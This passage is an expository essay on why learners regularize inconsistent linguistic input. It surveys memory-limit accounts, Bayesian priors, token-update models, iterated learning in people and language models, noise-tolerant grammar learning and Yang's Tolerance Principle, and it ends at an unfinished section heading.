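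## What in the learner produces regularization?

A learner that gets two forms in a 60/40 mix and produces something more regular may have forgotten the rarer form. It may also keep repeating whatever it said last, expect consistency from the start, or adjust to each example in a way that exaggerates whatever is common. All of these make the output more consistent, but they differ in what the learner still knows about the input and in which form it ends up favoring. Which form it favors matters a lot for surpassing a teacher, because a learner that settles on one form at random is perfectly consistent but, on average, no more correct than before.

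### Limited memory

The best-known explanation is Newport's "less is more" hypothesis, from 1990. According to this hypothesis, people with limited memory have trouble storing and retrieving rare or inconsistent forms. A child who hears one determiner constantly and sixteen others occasionally may retain only the common one, while an adult remembers more of the others and reproduces them.

*The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) lists evidence for this, some of it from outside language. In an eight-option prediction task, people with less working memory were less likely to consider the rare options. Hudson Kam and Chang found that adults regularized an artificial language more when the words were harder to retrieve. Children regularize less when the new grammar comes with familiar English nouns, which leaves them less to remember.

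But forgetting alone doesn't favour the common form. A learner who has heard one form 60 times and another 40 times, and forgets half of the examples at random, is left with about 30 and 20. To regularize, the learner has to forget the rare form at a higher rate or do something further with the smaller sample. *Memory limitations alone do not lead to over-regularization* (Perfors, 2011) supports its title with experiments and a computational model. In *When do memory limitations lead to regularization?*, Perfors (2012) tried seven ways of burdening adults while they learned. According to Ferdinand and colleagues, none of them affected how much people regularized.

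Smith, Perfors and colleagues (2017), in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, conclude that memory limits may play some role in regularization but are unlikely to be the main cause. (Perfors co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent verdict.) They also note that people regularize more in language tasks than in closely matched tasks without language. We would not expect this difference if the cause were a general shortage of memory.

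### Words and marbles

Ferdinand and colleagues tested 512 adults to separate the effects of mental load and language. Some people watched ten marbles of two colours come out of a container, perhaps seven blue and three orange, and then showed what another ten draws might look like. Others saw an object named ten times with two invented words and then named it ten times themselves. The easy versions used one container or object, while the hard versions used six mixed together, each with its own two colours or words and its own ratio.

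The researchers measured how much of the entropy in the input was missing from each person's output:

| | One item | Six items |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles | no detectable loss | 26% of the variation lost |
| Words | 28% lost | 53% lost |

Memory load and language each removed about a quarter of the variation, and their effects were additive. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because people regularized a single pair of words even though they had no trouble with a single pair of marble colours. The effect of load is less certain, because the high-load versions took about three times as long and some people may have got bored.

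Afterwards, the researchers asked people to estimate the ratios they had seen. With six items the estimates were noisier, but they were no more regular than the input. Many people who had given an object the same name nearly every time could evidently still report that it had two. If memory limits were at work, they seem to have affected retrieval and not storage. (A slider may tap more deliberate knowledge than naming does, so the two measures aren't perfectly comparable.)

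The people who regularized did not reliably choose the majority word. With six objects, 26% of the naming sequences that became more regular did so by over-using the *rarer* word. This happened somewhat more often when the rarer word had appeared early. Across all participants, the majority word's average share did not rise in either word condition. If the majority word had been the correct one, these adults as a group would have been more consistent than their teacher but no more accurate.

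### Regularizing while speaking

If people still know the forms they leave out, regularization may happen when they speak. Schwab, Lew-Williams and Goldberg (2018), in *When regularization gets it wrong*, tested this with six-year-olds and two made-up words, "po" and "dax". One word went with three male puppets and the other with three female puppets, and each also went with one inanimate object. The children heard one word twice as often as the other. The variation followed a rule, which adults learned easily. They were right 99% of the time with familiar puppets and 90% with new ones.

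Of the 20 children who had to produce the sentences, 17 relied heavily on one word, and seven of those never used the other. Another 20 children had the same training but only had to choose between two spoken sentences, such as "moop dax mother" and "moop po mother". None showed a strong preference for either word, and they were right 67% of the time with familiar puppets, compared with 59% for the children who spoke. Neither group did better than chance on new puppets. So the children who chose had not learned the gender rule, but they hadn't learned a one-word rule either, because a child who believed that "dax" was always right would have kept choosing it.

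Schwab and colleagues suggest that saying a word makes it easier to retrieve next time, so a child who is unsure of the system keeps saying the same word. The results fit a very crude version of this idea, in which each child picks a first word in the proportions heard, two to one, and then sticks with it. Two-thirds of the children would then use the common word and one-third the rare one. Of the 17 children who relied on one word, 11 chose the common word and 6 the rare one, which is the closest possible split to two to one.

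On average, a group like this uses the majority form no more often than a group of matchers, because a third of the children consistently use the minority form. The adults with six objects may have been doing roughly the same. But sticking with a first choice can't fully explain the experiment by Austin and colleagues, where children heard a form 67% of the time and used it 86% of the time. Those children must also have favoured the majority form somehow.

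Keogh, Kirby and Culbertson (2024) burdened people's working memory either while they learned an artificial language or while they produced it. A burden during production led to the loss of all types of variation, which a simple model of speakers priming themselves could explain. But random variation can also become more regular by acquiring a pattern, as when each noun gets its own marker, and they found that biases in learning explained this better. So "regularization" may refer to two processes, the loss of forms and the development of a pattern in how forms are used.

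Speakers may also drop variation on purpose. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment by Perfors in which adults learned a form that appeared 60% of the time and normally used it at about that rate. When Perfors asked them to produce the same labels as another participant, whom they couldn't contact, they used it about 80% of the time. Favoring the more common form is a sensible way to coordinate with a stranger, and it requires knowing which form is more common. In another experiment, people became more regular when they thought they were communicating with a person, although their partner was a computer that kept to the original proportions.

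### A prior that favours extremes

Perhaps learners expect consistency before they hear anything. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a speaker uses the first of two forms. A common way to write this expectation is a symmetric Beta prior, which gives each value of $\theta$ a weight proportional to

$$\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{a-1}.$$

The number $a$ sets the shape of the curve. If $a=1$, all values are equally plausible. If $a$ is greater than 1, the learner expects the two forms to be about equally common. If $a$ is less than 1, the curve is U-shaped, so the learner expects a speaker to use one form almost always or almost never.

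Suppose that the learner then hears the first form $k$ times and the second $b$ times. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of those examples, $\theta^k(1-\theta)^b$. The most probable value of $\theta$ is then

$$\hat\theta=\frac{k+a-1}{k+b+2a-2},$$

as long as the learner has heard each form at least once. When $a=0.05$, the effect is the same as taking 0.95 off each tally before working out the proportion. This hurts the smaller tally more, so the majority form gains. But 0.95 matters much less to a large tally than to a small one:

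| Examples heard, always two to one | Learner's estimate for the main form |
|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.95 |
| 6 and 3 | 0.71 |
| 84 and 42 | 0.67 |

After 126 examples, the prior has almost no effect. Making it more extreme doesn't help, because even with $a$ close to 0, the prior subtracts at most one example from each tally. Splitting the examples among six nouns, each with its own tally of 14 and 7, raises the estimate only to 0.68. To reach the 86% that Austin's young learners produced, a learner with this prior would have to base its estimate on three or four examples, far fewer than those children heard over several days.

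So this explanation needs a learner that takes in little of what it hears, perhaps because its memory is poor. Random forgetting doesn't regularize by itself, but a learner who has this prior and remembers only 2 of 84 uses of one form and 1 of 42 of the other will raise the more common form from 67% to 95%. Children and adults could then share the same expectation, and adults would match the proportions they heard because they remember enough to overrule it. That seems to me the most natural way to defend "less is more", though Perfors burdened adults as they learned and they still didn't regularize, which counts against it.

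A learner might also draw $\theta$ at random, with more probable values coming up more often, instead of picking the most probable one. Learners in the model that Smith and colleagues use do this. Their average use of the main form is $(k+a)/(k+b+2a)$, which is 66.5% after 6 examples of the main form and 3 of the other, very slightly below the teacher's rate. Individual learners scatter to both sides of that average, some of them close to 0 or 1. This is again regularization with no average gain for the majority form, much like what Ferdinand and colleagues observed. Whether a learner with this prior tends to surpass its teacher therefore depends on how it chooses $\theta$.

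### An update rule with no prior about language

In *When learners surpass their models*, Mandelshtam and Komarova get regularization from a learner with no expectations about language. The learner has $L$ tokens, divided between two forms, and uses each form in proportion to its tokens. Whenever it hears a form, it moves one token to that form from the other. If the form it hears already has all the tokens, nothing changes.

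Suppose a learner with $L=10$ starts with five tokens on each form. When it hears form 1, it moves one token to that form and then uses it 60% of the time. If it hears form 2 next, it moves the token back. If the teacher uses form 1 in 70% of examples, the learner adds a token to form 1 seven times in ten and removes one three times in ten, for an average gain of 0.4 tokens per example. A learner that matched the teacher would stop at seven tokens, but this rule doesn't stop there, so the learner continues until all ten tokens are on form 1. After that, each form 2 it hears moves one token away, and the next few examples usually bring it back.

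Write $\nu$ for the teacher's rate of using form 1, and $\lambda=\nu/(1-\nu)$ for the odds. In the long run, the learner is $\lambda$ times as likely to have $m$ tokens on form 1 as to have $m-1$. Averaging over all the possible numbers of tokens gives the learner's expected use of form 1:

$$P(L,\nu)=1-\frac{1}{L(\lambda-1)}+\frac{L+1}{L(\lambda^{L+1}-1)}.$$

For a 70% teacher, $\lambda=7/3$ and $\lambda^{11}$ is about 11,000, so the second fraction is close to zero. The first fraction is 0.075, so the learner uses form 1 about $1-0.075=92.5\%$ of the time.

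| Teacher's use of a form | Learner's, $L=1$ | $L=5$ | $L=10$ | $L=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 86% | 92.5% | 99% |
| 57% | 57% | 66% | 74% | 97% |
| 40% | 40% | 28% | 19% | 2% |

If $\nu$ is above one half, $\lambda$ is above 1, so each extra token on form 1 makes a state more likely, and the learner spends most of its time in states where form 1 has most of the tokens. Mandelshtam and Komarova prove that the learner then uses form 1 more often than the teacher does whenever $L$ is greater than 1. Neither the proof nor the rule depends on which form is correct. If the teacher uses the correct form 40% of the time and a single wrong form the rest of the time, the learner boosts the wrong form to 81%.

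Simon's parents used the wrong vehicle handshape 57% of the time. With $L=10$, the formula predicts 74% for Simon, and his actual rate was 73%. For input that is 70% correct, the same $L$ predicts 92.5%, and Simon was almost 90% correct on motion and location. The fit is good for a formula with one adjustable number, although the vehicle calculation treats all the other handshapes as one.

When there are more than two forms, the most common one can gain even without a majority. Each time the learner hears a form, it slightly weakens all the others, and in simulations a form with a 40% share gained on forms with 35% and 25%. The learner also takes longer to settle when the leading form is less common, which fits the suggestion that Simon was late with handshapes because his parents were so inconsistent about them.

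Unlike with the Beta prior, extra data doesn't weaken the effect, because new examples keep overwriting old ones. A learner with $L=7$ that hears a two-to-one mixture will use the main form 86% of the time however long it listens. The figure for Austin's children is also 86%, but I wouldn't read much into the match, because $L$ can be chosen to come close to any figure between 67% and 100%.

The model is worse at explaining people who match the input frequencies. Only $L=1$ gives matching, and a learner with one token repeats the last form it heard. A group of these learners would average 70%, but each would be perfectly consistent when tested, whereas most adults in Hudson Kam and Newport's experiments individually varied between forms. The model also doesn't explain learners who settle on the minority form well. After a two-to-one input, the main form makes up half or less of an $L=10$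 learner's tokens only about 3% of the time, but 6 of Schwab's 20 speakers favoured the rarer word.

This rule also conflicts with "less is more", the idea that children regularize because they retain less. A learner with a larger $L$ changes more slowly, so old examples influence it for longer, and it regularizes *more*.

(Mandelshtam and Komarova describe their learner as having no explicit innate biases. It has none about grammar. But a rule that pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 is an inductive bias in the sense used here, whether or not anyone writes it as a prior.)

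### Passing a language down a chain

A single learner with plenty of data may show so little of its bias that it appears to match the frequencies in its input. In *iterated learning*, each learner's output becomes the next learner's input, so small distortions can build up and make the bias easier to see.

In 2007, Griffiths and Kalish analyzed an idealized chain of learners who share the same prior and each hear only the previous learner's output. Each learner applies Bayes' rule with a correct understanding of how speakers produce their examples, then picks a language at random in proportion to its probability given those examples. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if the chain can move between all the possible languages, the share of generations that speak each language settles at that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard.

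If the current speaker's language is a random draw from the prior, the examples follow the distribution that a Bayesian learner with that prior expects. Averaging the learner's updated beliefs over everything it might hear then gives back the prior. So the next learner's language is also a random draw from the prior, and the same holds for every later learner in the chain.

This chain reveals the bias without enlarging it. If learners choose the *most probable* language instead, a tiny preference can have a large effect. In a simple case, languages A and B have prior probabilities of 51% and 49%. Each learner hears two examples, each with an 80% chance of pointing to the speaker's actual language. Two matching examples outweigh the prior, but when the examples disagree, the learner chooses A because its prior is slightly higher. The pupil of an A speaker switches to B only if both examples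 point to B, which happens 4% of the time. The pupil of a B speaker switches to A if at least one example points to A, which happens 36% of the time. In the long run, A has a share of $0.36/(0.36+0.04)=90\%$. If learners picked a language at random in proportion to its probability, A's share would be 51%.

In a 2009 experiment, Reali and Griffiths passed names for objects from one adult to the next. Each adult changed the input only slightly, but the changes accumulated and the unpredictable variation gradually disappeared. A U-shaped Beta prior described their behaviour best. Smith and colleagues give its $a$ as 0.26, and a later paper on language models gives about 0.03, both well below 1. When the task was about coin flips, people added variation. But they followed one coin rather than six objects, so the number of items may have mattered as well as the type of task. Ferdinand and colleagues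 designed the marble experiment partly to separate these two factors.

Smith and Wonnacott's 2010 experiment shows how variation can disappear as a language passes along a chain of learners, each learning from the previous one. The initial language marked plurals with "fip" or "tay" at random. Most of the adults reproduced the mixture so closely that the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish their usage from exact matching. But nobody matches perfectly, and one person might happen to say "fip" a little too often with giraffes. The next learner picked up this accidental preference and exaggerated it. After five generations, some chains used a single marker, but the most common outcome was a predictable system in which some nouns always took "fip" and others always took "tay", a rule that was not in the original language and that no one had intended to teach.

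You can't predict where a chain of learners will end up just from how much one learner regularizes. Ferdinand and colleagues calculated the long-run result from their participants' responses. People with six containers of marbles and people with one object to name removed similar amounts of variation, but the marble chains would be completely regular only about 40% of the time, and the word chains about 80%. Someone who has only heard one word for an object almost never starts using another, so once a word chain becomes consistent, it tends to stay that way.

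Chains can also hide a bias when each learner hears several people. Smith and colleagues simulated learners who heard the pooled speech of several people with the same U-shaped prior. Random differences between the speakers partly cancelled out, and with ten speakers per generation the original mixture was still largely intact after five generations. In an experiment with 150 adults, the mixture also changed more slowly when each generation had two people instead of one. Labelling each sentence with the cartoon alien that had supposedly said it made no difference. Since most children learn from more than one person, these results make it harder to explain a new language by what one child does.

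Culbertson and Kirby (2016) argue in *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* that if chains of learners can magnify weak biases into near-universal features of language, there is little selection pressure for strong ones. A pattern found in almost every language is therefore weak evidence that learners have a strong constraint. They suspect that a general preference for simplicity produces much of the regularization, because a language with random variation takes longer to describe.

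### Chains of language models

Language models can also form chains, when developers train them on text that other models wrote. Researchers knew that this can lead to *model collapse*, in which rare words and constructions disappear and the output grows more uniform. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, asked whether these losses resemble the effects of iterated learning. They ran ten generations with two small open models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each generation, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. Reusing the same original model mirrors the assumption that all learners share a prior.

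With LLaMA-2, the share of regular forms in a set of test verbs rose from 62% to 87% in English, from 48% to 70% in German and from 71% to 91% in Turkish. The models' English became more consistent but also worse. Rare irregular verbs were regularized first, with "wringed" replacing "wrung" by the third generation, while "went" lasted much longer. The rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

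Guo and colleagues also scored how systematically sentence form followed meaning. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When they began with fully regular artificial text, the score started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33. They take this convergence from different starting points as a sign that the chains were approaching the model's prior.

I find the parallel with Bayesian learners less convincing. The original model wrote the first generation's passages, and only 64% of its test verbs were regular. If its output reflects the prior, the chain should have stayed near that figure, but it rose to 87%. The sampling settings may be another cause. The researchers used a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely words, both of which favour common forms in every generation. At a temperature of 0.5 the tenth generation was 92% regular, and at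 1.0 it was 81%. Guo and colleagues themselves describe the parallel as a structural correspondence, not a proven equivalence.

Selecting text by quality changed the outcome. When a larger model kept the 70% of passages that scored highest on tests of question answering, consistency and summarizing, the form-and-meaning score was still 0.48 after ten generations, and regular verbs rose only to 71%. Keeping a random 70% had almost no effect. The larger model's filter gave each generation some evidence about quality that the previous generation's word frequencies did not contain.

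## Is a preference for consistency enough to find the right rule?

Nobody filters parents' speech for a child the way the larger model filtered text. If several consistent grammars fit what a child hears, a child who settles on the right one probably relies on expectations about what grammars are like.

Perkins and Hunter tested this by simulating a learner for each of their two candidate biases. One has only the general preference for extremes. The other assumes that its input comes from a strict grammar plus noise, with the amount and form of the noise not specified in advance.

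### Eight "ka" and two "bo"

Suppose a learner hears ten determiners, eight of them "ka" and two "bo", and considers two grammars, one in which the determiner is always "ka" and one in which it is always "bo". Perkins and Hunter picture each grammar as a bag of coins. The "ka" bag contains coins with "ka" on both sides, mixed with noise coins that land on "ka" with some unknown probability. The "bo" bag contains the same noise coins, but its other coins have "bo" on both sides.

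If the "ka" bag produced the data, six of the ten flips might have used two-sided coins. The other four would then have used noise coins, and must have come up as two "ka" and two "bo". The learner has no information about how the noise coins are weighted, so it treats every result from zero to four "ka" as equally likely, which gives two "ka" a probability of 1/5. If all ten flips used noise coins, there are eleven possible results, and the probability of the observed one falls to 1/11. The probability is highest, at 1/3, with eight two-sided coins and two noise coins.

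The learner can't tell how many flips were noise, so it averages over all eleven possibilities, from no two-sided coins to ten. Nine or ten two-sided coins would contradict the data and contribute nothing. The probability of the data under the "ka" grammar is therefore

$$\frac{1}{11}\left(\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{4}+\dots+\frac{1}{11}\right)\approx 0.138.$$

The "bo" bag can explain at most two flips with its two-sided coins, which leaves at least eight to noise:

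$$\frac{1}{11}\left(\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{11}\right)\approx 0.027.$$

If the two grammars were equally plausible to begin with, "ka" is now about five times as probable as "bo". The learner had no prior preference for "ka" and no estimate of the error rate. It favours "ka" because that grammar leaves less for noise to explain. (The same arithmetic would favour a wrong form that the teacher used most of the time, such as the handshape that Simon's parents used for vehicles.)

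### More data, stronger or weaker

The two learners respond to extra data in opposite ways. The input in the table is always in a two-to-one ratio, as in the experiment by Austin and her colleagues. The middle column repeats the estimates from the last section, and the right column applies the coin calculation to the same numbers.

| Examples heard | Preference for extremes: estimated rate of the main form | Strict rule plus noise: probability that the main form is the rule |
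|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 95% | 65% |
| 6 and 3 | 71% | 70% |
| 84 and 42 | 67% | 73% |

A learner that expects a strict rule becomes more confident as it hears more, because it gets better at separating the rule from the noise. So it doesn't need a poor memory to regularize.

But the increase soon levels off. With two-to-one input, the probability never gets much above 73%, because noise that can take any proportion could produce a two-to-one mixture by itself. If each child adopted one of the two grammars with these probabilities, the group would use the main form 73% of the time. If every child adopted the more probable grammar, the group would use it 100% of the time. The real children used it 86% of the time, so this model, like the other one, depends on an extra assumption about how learners choose.

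An experiment that varied the amount of exposure could distinguish between the two accounts, but the existing experiment can't. Perkins and Hunter note that the children behaved the same way in all three speaking tests. However, the children had heard 126 examples before the first test, and by then both learners would have almost stopped changing.

### Finding the order of words

The determiner experiment has no right answer for a learner to find, so Perkins and Hunter also looked at word order in speech to young children, which has one.

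About 15% of what English-learning one-year-olds hear is questions like "Which dog is she chasing?", which often put the object first. Infants learn the basic order before they can recognize such questions as a special type. To simulate this, the researchers reduced real sentences in English, French and Japanese to strings of noun phrases and verbs, roughly as a 15-month-old might perceive them. The noisy-grammar learner received 50 strings per language and chose among four strict orders. Over 30% of the strings did not fit the true grammar, but the learner still favoured subject-verb-object for English and French and subject-object-verb for Japanese.

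It did so even when the researchers added a fifth grammar that allowed any order. This grammar covered more of the strings but was too flexible to predict any of them well.

The comparison learner had a single grammar containing every possible rule, and a very strong preference for using each rule almost always or almost never. It became consistent in English and French, but it was as likely to settle on object-verb-subject as on subject-verb-object. A string with a noun on each side of the verb fits both orders equally well, and a preference for consistency doesn't favor either one.

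The other learner seems to have found the right order because it expected a normal sentence to have a subject, but not necessarily an object. The most common English string, 34% of the total, was one noun followed by a verb. If every normal sentence needs a subject, that noun is the subject, so subjects come first. When Perkins and Hunter removed this expectation and kept everything else, including the division into rules and noise, the learner could no longer separate the two orders in English. In French, it wrongly gave the highest probability to subject-object-verb. Expecting a strict rule under the noise was therefore not enough, because the learner also needed to expect the right sort of rule.

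### What "ga" and "o" mark

Japanese poses a harder problem. Speakers can put "ga" after the subject and "o" after the object, but they often omit these markers, drop the nouns or change the word order. A child has to work out both what each marker does and what the basic word order is.

The researchers gave the learners 50 strings from speech to Japanese children. Each had one verb and at least one noun marked with "ga" or "o", but none contained both markers. Only 45% of the strings fitted the core rules of the true grammar, and these consisted of a noun with "ga" followed by the verb. There were eight candidate grammars, one for each combination of the four word orders with the two ways of assigning the markers. The noisy-grammar learner gave the highest probability to the correct one, which has subject-object-verb order and marks subjects with "ga" and objects with "o".

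It could learn this from such poor data partly because it can accept part of a sentence and reject the rest. Perkins and Hunter explain in *Noise-tolerant learning as selection among deterministic grammatical hypotheses* (2023) that treating a whole sentence as noise would throw away its useful parts. In 13% of the Japanese strings, a noun with "o" came before the verb and there was no subject. The learner can treat the missing subject as noise and still count the rest as evidence that objects come before verbs. If it instead took "o" to mark subjects and "ga" to mark objects, those strings would become perfectly regular, but the much larger group with "ga" would be missing their subjects.

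The learner that only preferred extremes also became more regular. It almost always gave "ga" and "o" the same function, with both marking subjects in some analyses and objects in others. It placed the marked nouns before the verb 88% of the time, about as often as they came before it in the data. Perkins and Hunter suggest that the learner grouped the two markers because they appeared in similar positions in the 50 strings and never appeared together. A child who drew the same conclusion would be consistent but couldn't use the markers to tell who was chasing whom. Giving this learner the correct word order in advance didn't solve the problem.

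### What the successful learner already knew

The obvious objection is that Perkins and Hunter included the right answer among the learner's eight options. They also specified in advance which words were nouns and verbs, that sentences need subjects, and that one marker goes with subjects and the other with objects. The options did not include verb-subject-object order, so the learner could not have learned the word order of Irish. The Japanese test also left out sentences with no marked noun, other particles that children have to distinguish from "ga" and "o", and verbs whose objects take "ga".

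The comparison learner had none of these expectations, so this result does not show that numerical preferences must fail. Perkins and Hunter acknowledge that an asymmetric prior might have some of the same effect. Such a prior could push the probability of having a subject towards 1, instead of pushing every probability towards the nearer extreme. They think it would be harder to express what the learner knows about the markers this way, because that expectation links two rules. Either marker may go with subjects, but the other should then go with objects.

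They also leave open whether children are born with these expectations or learned them earlier. If children learned them, researchers would have to explain how a child can discover that sentences need subjects before knowing where the subjects are.

### How many exceptions can a rule survive?

A learner that treats some of its data as noise may discard something the teacher meant. For example, "Which dog is she chasing?" is correct English, but it is noise to an infant learning basic word order. Perkins and Hunter's solution is for the child to return to the leftover sentences after learning the basic order, and use them to learn how questions work.

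This doesn't help with a word like "went", because no further rule will produce it. The child has to memorize it and still learn that most verbs take "-ed". Yang, in *A User’s Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, proposes an exact limit on how many such exceptions a rule can have. If a rule could apply to $N$ words and $e$ of them are exceptions, a learner will extend the rule to new words only if

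$$e\le\frac{N}{\ln N}.$$

The idea behind the formula is that learners choose whichever system lets them find words faster. Without a rule, a speaker searches a list of all $N$ words, with the most common first. With a rule, the speaker searches only the list of exceptions, and applies the rule if the word isn't there. Each exception therefore slows down every regular word. Yang assumes that each step down a list takes one unit of time and that word frequencies follow Zipf's law, by which the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With $H_N=1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1N$, the average search takes

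$$\frac{N}{H_N}\ \text{ without a rule, and }\ \frac{e}{N}\cdot\frac{e}{H_e}+\left(1-\frac{e}{N}\right)e\ \text{ with one.}$$

For nine words, searching the full list takes 3.18 units of time on average. A rule with four exceptions is slightly faster, at 3.08, and a rule with five is slower, at 3.44. The simple formula gives nearly the same limit, 4.1 exceptions.

The limit depends on how many different words follow the rule, not on how often people say them. Learners should apply the rule to every new word while the exceptions stay below the limit, but have no general rule once there is even one exception too many. The limit allows a larger share of exceptions in small vocabularies (4 in 10 words, but only 144 in 1,000), which Yang sees as support for the idea that "less is more".

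In five million words of speech to English-learning children, Yang found 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. The limit for 1,022 verbs is 147 exceptions, so the "-ed" rule holds. The pattern in "ring" and "rang" fails because only three of the eight verbs ending in "-ing" change to "-ang". The other five are exceptions, and the limit for eight verbs is three.

### Nine nouns

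Schuler, Yang and Newport, in *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, taught a language with nine nouns to 15 children aged five to eight and 20 adults. Some learned a version in which five nouns formed their plural with "ka" and the other four took different markers, such as "po" or "tay". The rest learned a version in which three nouns took "ka" and six were exceptions. Each noun always took the same marker. The researchers used the "ka" nouns most often, so "ka" was the most common marker in both versions. They then asked participants for the plurals of six new nouns.

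| | Five regular nouns, four exceptions | Three regular nouns, six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Plural sentences with "ka" in the input | 75% | 58% |
| Children's use of "ka" with new nouns | 92% | 17% |
| Adults' use of "ka" with new nouns | 65% | 52% |

Six of the seven children in the first group used "ka" every time, compared with one of the eight in the second. Adults stayed close to the percentages they had heard.

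A child who maximized would have used "ka" in both versions, because it was always the most common marker. But the children whose version had six exceptions mostly left new nouns unmarked. Austin's young learners did favour the most common form, even when it had only a 40% share, but the markers they heard varied unpredictably on the same noun, so they couldn't memorize a marker for each noun. In the "ka" experiment, each noun always had the same plural. Children seem to treat forms as competing when they vary freely, but to learn a form as a fact about a particular word when it always goes with that word.

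However, the experiment is a weak test of the exact limit. It did not include the case of five exceptions, and a child who simply required a majority of nouns to follow the rule would have behaved the same way. *The threshold of rule productivity in infants* (Shi and Emond, 2023) provides better evidence from 14-month-olds tested on a word-order rule. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) reports that the infants heard 16 example sentences, for which the limit is 5.77 exceptions. They learned the rule when 11 sentences followed it and 5 did not, but failed with 10 and 6, although 10 is still a clear majority. Infants who heard no exceptions did about as well as those who heard five.

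Yang's related *Sufficiency Principle* covers cases where learners have seen $M$ out of $N$ words follow a pattern and have no evidence about the rest. They extend the pattern to all $N$ only if $N-M$ is below $N/\ln N$. With nine nouns, they need to have seen at least five follow the pattern. Schuler, Horowitz and colleagues, in *The Sufficiency Principle*, applied this to inconsistent input. They pointed out that earlier experiments had found regularization when the main form made up at least 40% of the input. They tested children with main forms above and below Yang's threshold, and the children regularized only when the main form met it.

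This result is hard to reconcile with Sarah, the deaf girl who regularized parts of verbs that her mother produced only about 15% of the time. The principle depends on the number of words, not occasions, so it could still apply if her mother used the correct parts at least sometimes with most verbs. Checking this would require counting the mother's verbs.

### Does the limit hold?

*Intolerant Data* (Ma, Chodorow and Valian, 2022) tested the principle on recordings of eight children learning English. It counted the verbs each child had used up to the first error such as "seed" for "saw", which shows that the child already has the "-ed" rule. Seven of the eight had more irregular verbs than the principle allows. Adam, for example, had used 306 verbs, and 62 of them were irregular, above the limit of 53.5 for that many verbs.

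This discrepancy is less damaging than it looks, as Ma and colleagues partly acknowledge. The recordings capture only some of the words a child knows, and common English verbs are disproportionately irregular, so a small sample will probably contain a higher share of exceptions than the child's full vocabulary. Yang had already found the same discrepancy for two of the children and attributed it to sampling. He may well be right, but the principle depends on exact counts, which makes it hard to test when a child's full vocabulary can't be counted.

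Ma and colleagues also criticize the derivation of Yang's formula, which assumes that people use exceptions in proportion to their number and ignores which words are common. If seven of ten verbs are exceptions, then under the principle learners should not form a rule. They calculated that a rule would still be faster than a list if the three regular verbs ranked second, fifth and sixth in frequency, but not if they ranked last.

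But their calculation seems to count frequency twice. It weights each exception by its share of all uses, then again by the proportion of verbs that are exceptions. If each verb counts only by how often people use it, the first arrangement takes 3.78 units with a rule, the second takes 3.20, and the full list takes 3.42. So the order of the verbs in the list does matter, but in the opposite direction, since a rule saves time when the regular verbs are the rare ones. The criticism still applies in a different form, because a rule with the same number of exceptions can be faster or slower than the full list.

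Results from other experiments don't fit the principle either. Pankratz, Culbertson and Kirby (2025), in *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, taught some people eight words, four with one suffix and four with another. The principle allows only three exceptions among eight words, so neither suffix should have spread to new words. Others learned twelve words, eight with one suffix and four with the other, so only the more common suffix should have spread. The learners did not behave as predicted. Friedman and colleagues cite another recent experiment, by Jarosz and others, in which adults' willingness to extend a rule depended on how often they heard the words as well as on how many there were. Yang (2023), replying to a different critic, says that the principle was never meant to make frequency the only factor.

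Because Yang presents the principle as a theory of learning in general, Friedman and colleagues also tested it on a small language model trained from scratch. They trained it on a word-order rule like the infants' rule, with varying numbers of exceptions. The model's accuracy did not jump significantly at the predicted limit in any of the six cases they tested, and it often learned the rule with more exceptions than the principle allows. It also needed about 2,000 sentences, seen ten times each, to learn anything, while infants have learned such rules from eight sentences heard four times. So the sharp limit doesn't apply to every system that learns from examples, though it may still apply to children.

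(Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave the nine-noun language to two OpenAI models that are now out of date. One, o3-mini, used "ka" with new nouns 76% and 57% of the time, much like the adults. The other, GPT-4o, used it 42% and 5% of the time. Both had the same examples, so the difference must come from the models.)

### "Goed" and "I said them no"

Learning a rule can temporarily make a child's speech less accurate. Many children say "went" correctly at first, later say "goed" some of the time, and eventually return to "went". Their parents say "went" throughout. *How Wide the Divide?* relates this sequence to Yang's account, in which children first memorize regular and irregular verbs alike, so they have no rule to misapply. Once they have learned enough regular verbs, the rule becomes available and the errors start. The errors stop when children reliably retrieve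 the irregular forms as whole words.

When children make past-tense errors, they nearly always add "-ed" to an irregular verb rather than give a regular verb an irregular form. Schuler and colleagues cite a rate of about 8% for the first kind of error and at most 0.2% for the second, such as "wope" for "wiped". A general preference for common patterns would explain some of this difference, but children also hear groups of similar irregular verbs and hardly ever extend those patterns to other verbs.

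"Goed" is fairly easy for children to unlearn because they keep hearing "went". But when they say things like "I said them no" or "I delivered you pizzas", on the model of "I gave them a book", there is no different form of the verb that they regularly hear and that would show them the mistake. Never hearing a sentence is also poor evidence that it is wrong.

Yang suggests that children stop making these errors because their vocabulary grows. Among the 40 most frequent English verbs for giving or telling something to someone, 30 appear in this construction and 10 don't. That is below the limit of 10.8 exceptions for 40 verbs, so the child should generalize. Among the 50 most frequent, 16 don't appear in it, which is above the limit of 12.8. The child should then give up the general rule and remember which verbs allow the construction, perhaps with narrower rules for smaller groups of verbs.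 This calculation uses word frequencies and doesn't track any child's progress, but it shows how a learner could drop a rule without being corrected.

A child who stops saying "goed" keeps the past-tense rule and gets better at one exception, whereas a child who stops saying "I said them no" has, if Yang is right, given up the rule that produced it.

### Variation that speakers intend

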